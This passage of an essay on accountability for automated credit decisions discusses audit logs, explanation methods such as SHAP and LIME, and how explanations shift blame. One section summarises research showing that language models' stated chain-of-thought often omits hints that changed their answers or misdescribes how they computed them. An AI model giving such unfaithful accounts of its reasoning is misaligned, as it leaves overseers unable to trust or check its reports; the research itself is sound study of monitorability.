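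Even if the supervisor holds a copy, the chain cannot prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it. The bureau's false record would go into e_2 as delivered, and the chain would preserve the mistake. An event that nobody logged leaves no visible gap. The chain also cannot prove who wrote an entry. A digital signature helps, but it shows only that someone used the officer's key, and that person may not have been the officer.

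### From the choice to its owner and a forum

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes responsibility for an AI system in what an explanation should cover. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types of explanation. A "rationale explanation" gives the reasons for a decision. A "responsibility explanation" covers who develops, manages and uses the system, and whom to contact for a human review. The firm may need to show who is accountable at each stage and by what mechanism, and if it bought the system, it should include information about the supplier. A "data explanation" covers the inputs to a particular decision and where they came from.

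A bank that combined these types could tell the applicant much more than "debts too high". It could write that she scored 0.10 against a limit of 0.50, mainly because the named bureau had reported an open debt. It could add that the credit-risk department sets the limit and that a particular team will review the case if she sends proof of payment. She would then know where the mistake arose and whom to ask to correct it.

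The ICO does not require firms to give every recipient all six types of explanation, and for reviews it lets them name a role or team instead of a person. A role is enough for an applicant who wants her file reviewed, but a supervisor who wants to hold an individual to account would need internal records of who held that role when the bank set the limit.

This part of the argument assumes that somebody made the choice. The 0.50 might instead have been the vendor's default, which nobody at the bank discussed, and the bank's records would then contain no approval. Keeping a default is arguably also a choice, but that reply is much stronger if a rule already requires someone at the bank to consider the setting.

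Good records can clear people as well as implicate them. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) treat traceable responsibility as a component of human control, alongside understanding and the ability to intervene. They argue that how to allocate responsibility becomes clearer when people can prove they met reasonable obligations at the critical stage. An officer who had queried the debt and was ordered to sign anyway would want the log to contain both the query and the order.

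Finally, the evidence has to reach a forum in Bovens's sense. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, compares audit trails to aircraft "black boxes", which help independent analysts reconstruct events and assign responsibility. It also cautions that reports from compliance software are only an input to an audit. An institution still has to define the audit's scope, authority and independence, and what happens when the auditor finds a fault.

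### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers: the problem of many hands, the habit of excusing errors as "bugs", the use of the computer as a scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies them to machine learning.

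The problem of many hands is the hardest of the four for the argument from records. Nissenbaum observed that no single person in a software company makes all the development decisions, that separate groups write separate modules, and that the result depends on other software and on hardware. Machine learning adds stages and people. One team may define the task and choose the data, another may select and train a model, and a third may monitor it in use. Many teams also start from a model that another company trained, which was also the work of many people. A bias can enter with the data and grow when developers choose among candidate models.

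Cooper and colleagues nevertheless call tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier", which supports the case for keeping records at every stage. But a complete record only lists the contributions, without providing a rule for dividing responsibility among them. The applicant would have received the loan if the bureau had updated its entry, the bank had set the cut-off at 0.05, or the officer had overruled the score. Each of them can truthfully say that the others could have prevented the refusal.

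"Bugs" as a barrier to accountability have changed since 1996. Programmers once presented coding errors as unavoidable, and developers can now say the same of statistical errors with more justification. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, whose makers could dismiss any missed tumour as one of the expected 6%. Explaining an individual output may help distinguish such errors from faults with a definite cause, such as a false entry in a loan file. If the error is statistical, someone should still answer for the decision to use a system with that error rate, so the record should show who accepted it.

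Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. A bare reason such as "debts too high" can encourage people to blame the computer. Cooper and colleagues similarly object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it places responsibility on the technology instead of on those who build, own or operate it. The kind of responsibility explanation the ICO describes is a direct remedy for this misplaced blame, as long as the firm fills it in honestly.

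Explanations and logs do little to stop companies from owning software without accepting liability for it. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim liability in their terms of service, and a log cannot cancel that disclaimer. Some vendors also refuse independent audits, citing trade secrecy. An investigator can partly get around that refusal by testing a model with varied inputs, but this does not provide the vendor's training data or design records.

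### Fixing duties in advance

Supporters can reply that a forum need not work out afterwards which of many contributors was responsible if somebody has already assigned the duties. Cooper and colleagues suggest that, in principle, many or all of those involved could be designated as accountable actors. They recommend rigorous standards of care for the different stages of development and use, with an audit at each stage rather than only at the end. An actor could also be accountable because of its position, resources or ability to explain, even if it did not directly cause the harm.

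This fits an older view of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports that Ladd and Gotterbarn rejected accounts that focus on blame and punishment. They preferred a "positive" account, in which responsibility means identifying and fulfilling the duties that come with roles and relationships. Setting duties before any harm occurs also eases Kiener's dilemma over whom to call to account, because people would already know what they would have to answer for.

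In the loan example, the bureau could be required to update paid debts within a fixed time, and the vendor to document how heavily debts count. The head of credit risk would have to justify the cut-off every year. The officer would have to compare the file with the applicant's own papers, and the bank would have to give her time to do it. Under such rules, a gap in the records is itself evidence. If nobody can produce a justification for the 0.50 cut-off, the head of credit risk has failed in a duty, regardless of how the number was first chosen. But Cooper and colleagues caution that standards of care do not guarantee accountability on their own.

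They go further and favour strict liability for a range of harms produced by many hands. Whoever is best placed to prevent the harm would pay, so that victims no longer bear the cost of "bad luck". This is a problem for the case for explanation because, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, a defendant's reasons for acting are irrelevant to whether it is strictly liable. The strongest remedy for the problem of many hands would therefore let the applicant win compensation without any explanation of the decision.

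Records would still matter, because she would have to show that the defendant caused her loss, and a bank that paid her might want to recover the money from the bureau. Explanations would also still help people find the right thing to fix, which is the use Buijsman emphasises. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think statistical evidence suits strict liability where people can define good and bad outcomes precisely, but it cannot assign blame for a particular decision. They recommend explanation where the objectives are unclear and the inputs might be wrong, and the refused loan involved a wrong input.

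### When agents from several companies act in sequence

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in many steps, often by calling software tools or other agents. They increase the number of parties involved in a single decision. Suppose the bank now uses a coordinating agent that requests the applicant's record from the bureau's agent, sends her papers to another company's document-reading agent, and then passes everything to the vendor's scoring agent. The document-reading agent reads the proof of payment correctly but attaches it to the wrong account. The coordinating agent detects no conflict and reports the debt to the scoring agent as unpaid.

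Each company may have a complete log of its own part, but nobody can find the lost document without joining the four logs, which requires a shared identifier for the application and synchronised clocks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility for logging among three parties. Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. Deployers should configure the logging for their setting and protect it from tampering. The operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, should keep the trails coherent across agents and organisations.

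In this example, the bank is the operator, so the guidance gives it a duty in advance at the point where the trail of records would otherwise break. But the bank can't make the bureau or the document company keep adequate logs unless a contract or law obliges them to. It is also less clear who has the duty when agents from different companies deal with each other directly and no one operates a common layer.

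Hash chains can help when one company passes a message to another. Each company can record the hash of every message it receives and return a signed receipt to the sender. It would then be hard for the document company to deny that it received the proof of payment, although the receipt would not show why its agent attached the proof to the wrong account.

Legal requirements for such trails vary by field. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for records that connect the user's request, the retrieved data, the reasoning, the tool calls, any human approval and the final action in one recoverable chain. It finds that UN vehicle regulation R155 and the standard ISO/SAE 21434 already require this kind of traceability for vehicle software. It finds no equivalent for agents in power systems, robotics and drones, or communication networks, and predicts that the first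 requirement spanning these fields will come only after an incident.

Joining the logs does not establish whether anyone acted properly. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), which examines AI agents that write software, points out that organisations approximate traceability with ticket numbers, build numbers and consistent identifiers. A ticket can link the bank's threshold to an approval, but the record doesn't show whether the approval was justified. Cano Córdoba's thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), addresses one part of that judgement. It proposes measures of how much agency an automated system had and how far its behaviour appears intentional, which investigators could apply after a harm. These measures assess the system's behaviour, so a forum would still have to decide which company answers for it.

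*From Traceability to Justifiability* also cites a NIST design principle that security-relevant actions should be traceable to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". For the document agent, that entity could be the company that runs it, the bank that sent the papers or the applicant who supplied them. The logs can show who called whom, but whom the agent was acting for depends on the agreements between these parties, or on a law that overrides those agreements.

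## The objection that explanations may not show how a decision was made

The case for explanations and records relies on explanations to expose faults. An unfaithful explanation, one that does not match what produced the output, can lead an investigator to look for the fault in the wrong place. A bank whose model is too complex to follow usually relies on post hoc explanations, which a separate method generates after the model has produced a score. Critics object that these explanations can reflect the method's settings as much as the model, and that different methods often give different reasons for the same decision.

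### How three common methods work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates how a complex model behaves near one case. To explain the refused applicant's score, LIME creates many slightly altered copies of her file, some with more income and some with less debt. It runs each copy through the vendor's model and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble her real file. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the resulting scores, and presents that model's coefficients as the explanation. A coefficient of -0.03 for each €1,000 of debt would mean that, for files close to hers, another €1,000 of debt lowers the score by about 0.03. Someone has to choose how far to alter the copies and how quickly their weight falls as they become less like her file, and different choices can produce different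 coefficients.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different outcome. Given a target, here a score of 0.50, and a measure of distance between files, the method finds the file closest to the applicant's that reaches the target. It then reports how the two differ, for example "you would have received the loan if your debts had been €8,000 lower". Several files usually reach the target; a higher income, for instance, might also have worked. The distance measure determines which change the applicant hears about, because it sets how much extra income counts as equal to €1,000 less debt. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations in 2017. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) reports that Wachter and colleagues argued counterfactuals could help people contest decisions and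 could satisfy EU data protection law.

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper in game theory on how to divide the proceeds of a game fairly among its players. In the version for AI models, which people often compute with a method called SHAP, the players are the features in the file and the proceeds are the difference between the applicant's score and an average score. The calculation needs a value v(S) for every set of features S. One common definition of v(S) is the model's average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the other features have values drawn from a reference population. The share of feature i is then:

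`φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]`

N is the full set of n features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The last bracket is the change in the average score when feature i joins S. The fraction weights that change by the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering of all the features. A feature's share is therefore its average effect over all possible orderings.

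### One refusal with two main reasons

Suppose the vendor's model uses only income and debt. The applicant scores 0.10, and the average score in the reference population, A, is 0.70, so the two shares must add up to -0.60. The average score is 0.50 if the method keeps her income and draws debts from the population, and 0.40 if it keeps her debt and draws incomes.

Income and debt can come in either order. If income comes first, it moves the average from 0.70 to 0.50, a change of -0.20. If income comes second, the average moves from 0.40 to 0.10, a change of -0.30. Income's share is the average of these two changes, -0.25. The same steps for debt give changes of -0.30 and -0.40, and a share of -0.35. Debt has the larger share, so the bank reports "debts too high".

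Suppose the bank uses a different reference population, B, whose members earn more and borrow more than those in A. Their average score is still 0.70.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the population | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Her income, the population's debts | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Her debt, the population's incomes | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Her own score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Income's share | -0.25 | -0.40 |
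| Debt's share | -0.35 | -0.20 |

Both results are correct by the formula. The model, the file and the score have not changed, but the main reason is now "income too low". An applicant told that her income is too low has no particular reason to check the credit bureau's record of her debts, so she may not find the fault. Deleting the paid debt and running the model again would raise her score to 0.70, whichever population the bank had chosen.

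The reference population is one of several such choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods that divide an output among features and conclude that all of them depend on assumptions. For Shapley values, they find that the most consequential choice is often how to define v(S), the value assigned to a set of features S. The method could draw debts from everyone in the population, as above, or only from people whose incomes match the applicant's. The two definitions agree only when the features are statistically independent, which income and debt rarely are.

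### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of explanation method matters on real data in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They applied six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on the slope of the model's output, to models trained on four datasets. One dataset covered 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each, and another covered 4,937 criminal defendants with seven. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for several individuals. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, possibly because it had more features to rank.

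Results for text and images varied more. On news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which regions mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two of the slope-based methods ranked individual pixels in almost uncorrelated orders (0.001).

The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements in their own work. One described two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed about whether bankruptcy had counted towards the denial or against it. In a separate online study, 86% of the answers about how to resolve a disagreement were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing.

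Explanations can disagree without any of them being unfaithful. A LIME coefficient describes the effect of a small change to the applicant's file, while a Shapley value describes one feature's share of the gap between the model's output for that file and an average output, so both could be right. Sarpong and Commey therefore think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct. But an applicant who receives a single sentence from the bank cannot tell whether it describes an effect or a share.

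### Explanations that survive a scrambled model

A more direct test of faithfulness is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps this way. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the output. The group replaced what the model had learned with random numbers, and some methods still produced nearly the same map. Some maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model. The group concluded that people cannot tell whether a map depends on the model just by looking at it.

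*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that some of these findings may come from the choice of tasks. If a model recognises an object by its edges, a good explanation will look like the output of an edge detector. On new tasks designed to make a trained model and a random one rely on different parts of the image, two of the methods produced different maps for the two models.

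*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still found the problem when it applied the test to an image classifier by randomising its last three layers. For one method, SplitLRP, the maps from before and after the change had a similarity close to 1, the maximum, while a plain saliency map scored between 0.19 and 0.42. The paper treats the test only as a complementary check, because later work found shortcomings in it. The test can rule out an explanation that stays the same when the model changes, but it can't show that an explanation is accurate, since one that changes may still describe the model badly.

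### What attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of these failures occur no matter how well someone applies the method. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the score and the reference average. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's share depends only on that feature's own effect.

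If the vendor's model used only debt, completeness would require debt's share to be 0.10 - 0.70 = -0.60, whether repaying the next €500 raised the applicant's score, lowered it or left it unchanged. The share depends only on the score at her exact debt and the average elsewhere, and neither determines how her score would change if her debt changed slightly.

The theorem extends this to many features. Suppose someone uses the attributions to decide between two hypotheses, such as that the score rises or that it falls when a feature increases slightly. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst-case model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that:

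`specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity`

Tossing a coin without looking at the model gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant's file but have identical attributions.

The result holds only if the model comes from a class flexible enough to contain both of the constructed models, as neural networks of moderate size do, and the reference population includes people unlike the applicant. It does not apply to a linear model, for which most attribution methods work well. The proof covers only the worst case, so the group also ran experiments on eight datasets to see how the methods perform on models that people actually train. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and varied one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range, to check how the models behaved. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another complete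 and linear method, predicted whether increasing a feature would raise the output about as accurately as guessing. LIME and the slope-based methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a partial solution. It proves that standard attribution can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, but that attribution to groups of features can succeed. For the loan, this might mean reporting one share for income and debt together, which would be less likely to be wrong but would give the applicant less information.

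### When the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) turned these technical doubts into a legal argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They contrast cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging her own model, with adversarial ones, where the parties giving and receiving the explanation want different things. A developer who gets a puzzling result can change the settings or try another method, and learn from the comparison. A refused applicant receives one explanation, from a bank that may prefer not to reopen the case. Since there is usually no agreed correct explanation, she cannot show that the bank should have given a different one. The bank can therefore choose or shape an explanation that makes it look good.

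The argument is strongest for legal duties to explain, because people tend to invoke them when they are already in dispute. But it depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge. The bank loses a good customer when it acts on a false record, so it has some reason to want the bureau's mistake found, but much less reason to draw attention to its own choice of a 0.50 cut-off.

### Reasons that language models state

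Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning can mislead, although it looks more promising than a separate explanation method because it comes from the model itself and later steps can build on it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model's internal activity showed that it partly used a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

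Most measurements of whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer use planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor prefers option C. If the model switches to C, the hint changed its answer, and a complete account of its reasoning should mention the hint. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that biased prompts could lower accuracy by as much as 36% while the stated reasoning never mentioned the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

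Rates in newer studies are higher but very uneven. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the share of these in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those that referred to the model's own supposed earlier answer. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the increase is not good evidence that models have become more faithful.

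A decision subject would normally see the answer rather than the reasoning behind it, and the answer tends to disclose less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where the hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. A bank that kept only the final text would have lost the more informative record.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models in conditions closer to those in which AI agents work. They gave the models clues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. When an answer matched the preference, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the clue. All 15 models recorded this decision less often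 when the clue came through a software tool than when the same text was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed a related gap for seven models and widened it for four.

These clues were about opinions, not credit records, so the numbers may not apply to lending. But an agent that assessed loans would receive most of an applicant's file through tools, much of it as raw documents.

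Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. They argue that a written account has to compress what happened inside the model, so a missing hint may show that the account is incomplete rather than false. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots, the model's answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, so the reasoning had mattered even though it left out the hint. When they let models try a question 16 times, one model's chance of mentioning the professor's opinion at least once rose to nearly 90%. More attempts made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

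Their distinction matters for understanding models, but it helps a refused applicant less. If an explanation accurately describes three minor factors but leaves out the one that changed the outcome, it misleads her as much as a false one would. Incomplete reasoning is more useful to an investigator, who can combine it with other evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't do the task without it. On easier tasks, a model may reach its answer early and go on producing text that no longer affects it. Deciding a loan application from a short file might well be one of these easier tasks.

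### Using models that people can follow

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it and could replace it. A person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of those cases. Lima and colleagues also call for interpretable systems, partly because these keep attention on the developers' responsibilities. Rudin disputes that accuracy requires complexity, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a loan file. Krishna and colleagues take the more common view that complex models are often more accurate. The difference in accuracy probably depends on the task, and a vendor can measure it for credit scoring.

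Rudin suggested two rules that a standard could adopt. The stricter one would bar a black-box model from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require the developer to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. To adopt such a rule, ISO/IEC TS 6254 would have to rank interpretable components and post hoc methods, which it now describes without ranking. A standard would also have to define "interpretable" in a way that an assessor could check, perhaps by limiting the number of inputs, since a points table with 300 rows is too long for a person to follow.

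Even a short points table would leave some ambiguity about the main reason for a decision. Suppose the applicant gets 10 of a possible 50 points for income and 5 of a possible 30 for debt. She is 40 points below the maximum on income and 25 below on debt, so by that measure income is the main reason. But if the average applicant gets 25 points for income and 28 for debt, she is 15 points below average on income and 23 below on debt, which makes debt the main reason. Unlike with a black box, the bank can show her the whole table, and she can see both comparisons for herself.

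### Testing whether explanations are faithful

Those who want to keep complex models can answer that faithfulness is measurable. The explanation "debts too high" implies that lower debts would have raised the score, and anyone with access to the model can check this. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times with altered inputs, which can be more reliable than attribution.

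Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such tests for language models. In one case, a model was usually wrong about what a short piece of computer code would do. To test whether the names "max" and "min" in the code were misleading the model, an AI investigator replaced them with "a" and "b". The error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments of this kind, cost about $1 to $2. The group also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another AI system predict which changes would matter. For now, there is a stronger case for standards to require experiments on inputs than to rely on those tools.

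Barez and colleagues propose measures that would be easy to turn into requirements. They say developers should not treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further verification, should test its faithfulness rigorously, and should publish the results next to any claim that it explains the model. These measures are needed because about 22% of the 1,000 recent papers they examined relied on the chain of thought to explain how the model worked. For attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind a result. A bank that disclosed its reference population would at least let an expert see why income had overtaken debt.

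A standard would also have to name the test and the pass mark, which is harder. Young judged the same 10,276 responses in two ways and got overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. With a pass mark of 75%, the choice of method would decide the result. The standard would need to give the assessor access to the model and require the vendor to keep the version that scored the applicant. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft allows explanations that merely justify an output, and the standard would have to exclude them. A high average would not show that a particular applicant's explanation was faithful, so the standard would also need to provide for testing individual cases on request.

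### Accepting partial explanations for limited purposes

A more modest reply is that an incomplete explanation can still serve a particular purpose. Counterfactual explanations are the clearest example. The search has already run the altered file through the model, so the bank knows that the applicant would have scored at least 0.50 with €8,000 less debt. This is true of the model even if many other changes would also have worked. LIME can also be useful. If it showed that asking for a larger loan improved an applicant's chances, a developer would have good reason to look for an error in the model.

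However, an explanation's purpose has to fit the case. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse, which helps people change a decision they accept as correct, from contestability, which helps them challenge one they believe is wrong. A recourse explanation is based on the file as it stands, so this applicant would be told to pay off a debt she has already paid. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that explanations from LIME and counterfactual methods are not sufficient grounds for overturning a decision.

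This approach would require a standard to tie each explanation to a stated purpose and audience, and to make the explanation state its limits plainly. The lists of stakeholders and objectives in TS 6254 already make the first of these possible. The bank's letter might then say that lower debts would have led to approval under the current model, that other changes might have too, and that nobody had checked whether the debt figure was correct.

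## The objection that explanations put blame on the wrong party

Even if the bank's letter stated its limits, the applicant would read about her debts and the model, but not about the people who built the model or set the cut-off. Lima and colleagues argued in 2022 that such explanations can mislead people even when the reasons are true. Giving reasons can make an AI system look like an agent that deserves blame, or make the person who receives them look as if she had control over the outcome. Either way, people may pay less attention to the developers.

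### How reasons can shift blame

The argument about the AI system starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of blame, in which blaming someone means responding to the reasons behind her conduct when they fall short of what others can expect of her. Nobody resents a coin for landing on tails, because it has no reasons. But a system that reports "debts too high" sounds as if it had weighed reasons.

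Lima and colleagues draw on psychology to identify two ways that impression can lead to blame. People tend to see an act done for reasons as intentional, and they assign more blame for intentional harm. They also blame those who seem capable of preventing a harm, and explanations can make a system seem more capable than it is. In some experiments, people followed algorithmic recommendations too readily, partly because they trusted the accompanying explanations.

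There is good evidence that people blame machines. Stuart and Kneer (2021) note in *Guilty Artificial Minds* that a series of studies has found people blaming robots in certain contexts, although philosophers consider this "patently absurd". In one study that Lima and colleagues cite, people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges.

The argument about the decision subject rests on Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's account of "meaningful human control", which requires, among other things, that some person understands what the system can do and what effects it has in the world. An explanation written for the applicant seems to make her that person. She cannot change the cut-off or the weight the model gives to debt. But if the bank gives a counterfactual explanation, such as that €8,000 less debt would have led to approval, an onlooker may even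 conclude that she could have had the loan and failed to earn it.

Developers could exploit both impressions. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from a morally suspect act by leaving it to an algorithm. A vendor could do this by having its software display only reasons about the applicant's finances.

A critic might reply that a court or supervisor can hold the vendor liable no matter whom the public blames. Lima and colleagues answer that people resist laws that are far from their expectations, and that public opinion shapes new rules, as it did for genetically modified organisms. A more immediate concern with refused loans is that an applicant who thinks the refusal is her own fault has no reason to complain, so the supervisor may never hear of the case.

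Lima and colleagues still want explanations. They think developers should ask at the outset whether a system needs post hoc explanations, and should test these before release on users and the people the system makes decisions about. An explanation might also have to state that the system is not an agent. Above all, they want binding law to divide the duties in advance. They criticised the AI Act, then still a proposal, for letting developers "wash their hands" by assessing themselves against standards that private organisations could influence.

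### Operators who absorb the blame

The loan officer whose name is on the refusal can be blamed for a failure she had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in her position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

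Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also left a recurring blockage in the pipes unrepaired to keep the reactor running. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

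Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

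Elish attributes part of this pattern to certification, which makes her work relevant to technical standards. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, no certificate covers the failure, and only the pilot is left to blame. Article 14 of the AI Act could put the officer who uses a scoring model in the same position. Because she can override the score, a wrongful refusal can look like her failure to do so. An explanation on her screen could make her position worse, because the log would show that she had seen the reason and signed anyway.

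Not every failure produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, to give massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could learn of an overdose only from patients who felt pain, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of blame just after a highly publicised accident. In her two main cases, the system had also worked as designed. The system in the refused loan case worked as designed too, but the refusal attracts no publicity, so any blame on the officer would come from the bank or its supervisor.

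Elish's evidence consists of a few famous accidents and mostly American press coverage. It shows that people sometimes blame operators unfairly, but not how often. None of these operators received the kind of explanation that standards now describe; they had gauges and alarms, some of them misleading.

### Why seeing a system is not governing it

Ananny and Crawford question the assumption behind many transparency rules that people who can see how a system works can also control it. In *Seeing without knowing*, they list ten limits of the transparency ideal. One is that exposure changes little when the exposed party has nothing to fear from it. Their example is data brokers, which collect and sell personal information and have so far withstood calls for openness. The credit bureau may also have little to fear, since its customers are banks and the applicant cannot take her business elsewhere.

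Another limit of transparency is that it can shift blame onto individuals, who must find and interpret the information themselves. Once the bank has told the applicant why it refused her, the next step appears to be hers, even though she lacks the bank's staff and records. This can happen without anyone deceiving her. An organisation can also disclose so much that the important facts are hard to find.

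Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the relations between its people, data and institutions, and not only inside it. That approach fits the refused loan, where the false entry came from outside the model. *Transparent to whom* adds that people cannot hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience, which is close to Bovens's requirement of a forum. Both works are conceptual. They give reasons to expect that an explanation will not change who holds power, but they do not measure whether it shifts blame.

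### Three experiments on explanation and blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested whether explanations change whom people blame. They recruited 1,153 US residents online for three studies. Each participant read a short story and rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the AI system, its developer and its user deserved. The "user" was the organisation that had adopted the system. Participants decided for themselves what blame meant.

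In Study 1, 209 participants read about a software firm whose AI system rejects Taylor, a woman who has just graduated and applied for a junior developer job. One group read no reason for the rejection. Another read that the system rejected her because she lacked the necessary experience, and a third read that it rejected her because she was a woman.

The ordinary explanation did not significantly change how much participants blamed anyone. The discriminatory one raised blame of the developer from 3.51 to 5.25 and of the firm from 3.91 to 5.07, but left blame of the AI system almost unchanged. The effect sizes were 0.17 for the developer and 0.08 for the firm, on a scale where the researchers describe 0.02 as small and 0.06 as medium. These are values of partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once the other factors in the analysis are set aside.

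In Study 2, 406 participants read about a hospital whose AI system ranks emergency patients by urgency. Taylor arrives with symptoms of a heart attack, and the system classes her as non-critical. Depending on the version, the system gives no reason, cites her lack of pre-existing conditions, or cites her being a woman. After eight hours, she either receives medication or dies without proper care. The researchers added this difference in outcome because participants in Study 1 who saw the decision as more harmful had assigned more blame.

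Study 3 had 538 participants and used more versions of the hospital scenario. Taylor was either a woman or African American, and had symptoms of either a heart attack or kidney failure. The racial version made the discriminatory reason more realistic, because some doctors do use race in decisions about kidney disease. Participants found the reason based on race about as unfair as the one based on sex.

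| Study and party | No explanation | Ordinary explanation | Discriminatory explanation | Effect size (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI system | 3.25 | 2.68 | 3.18 | 0.01 |
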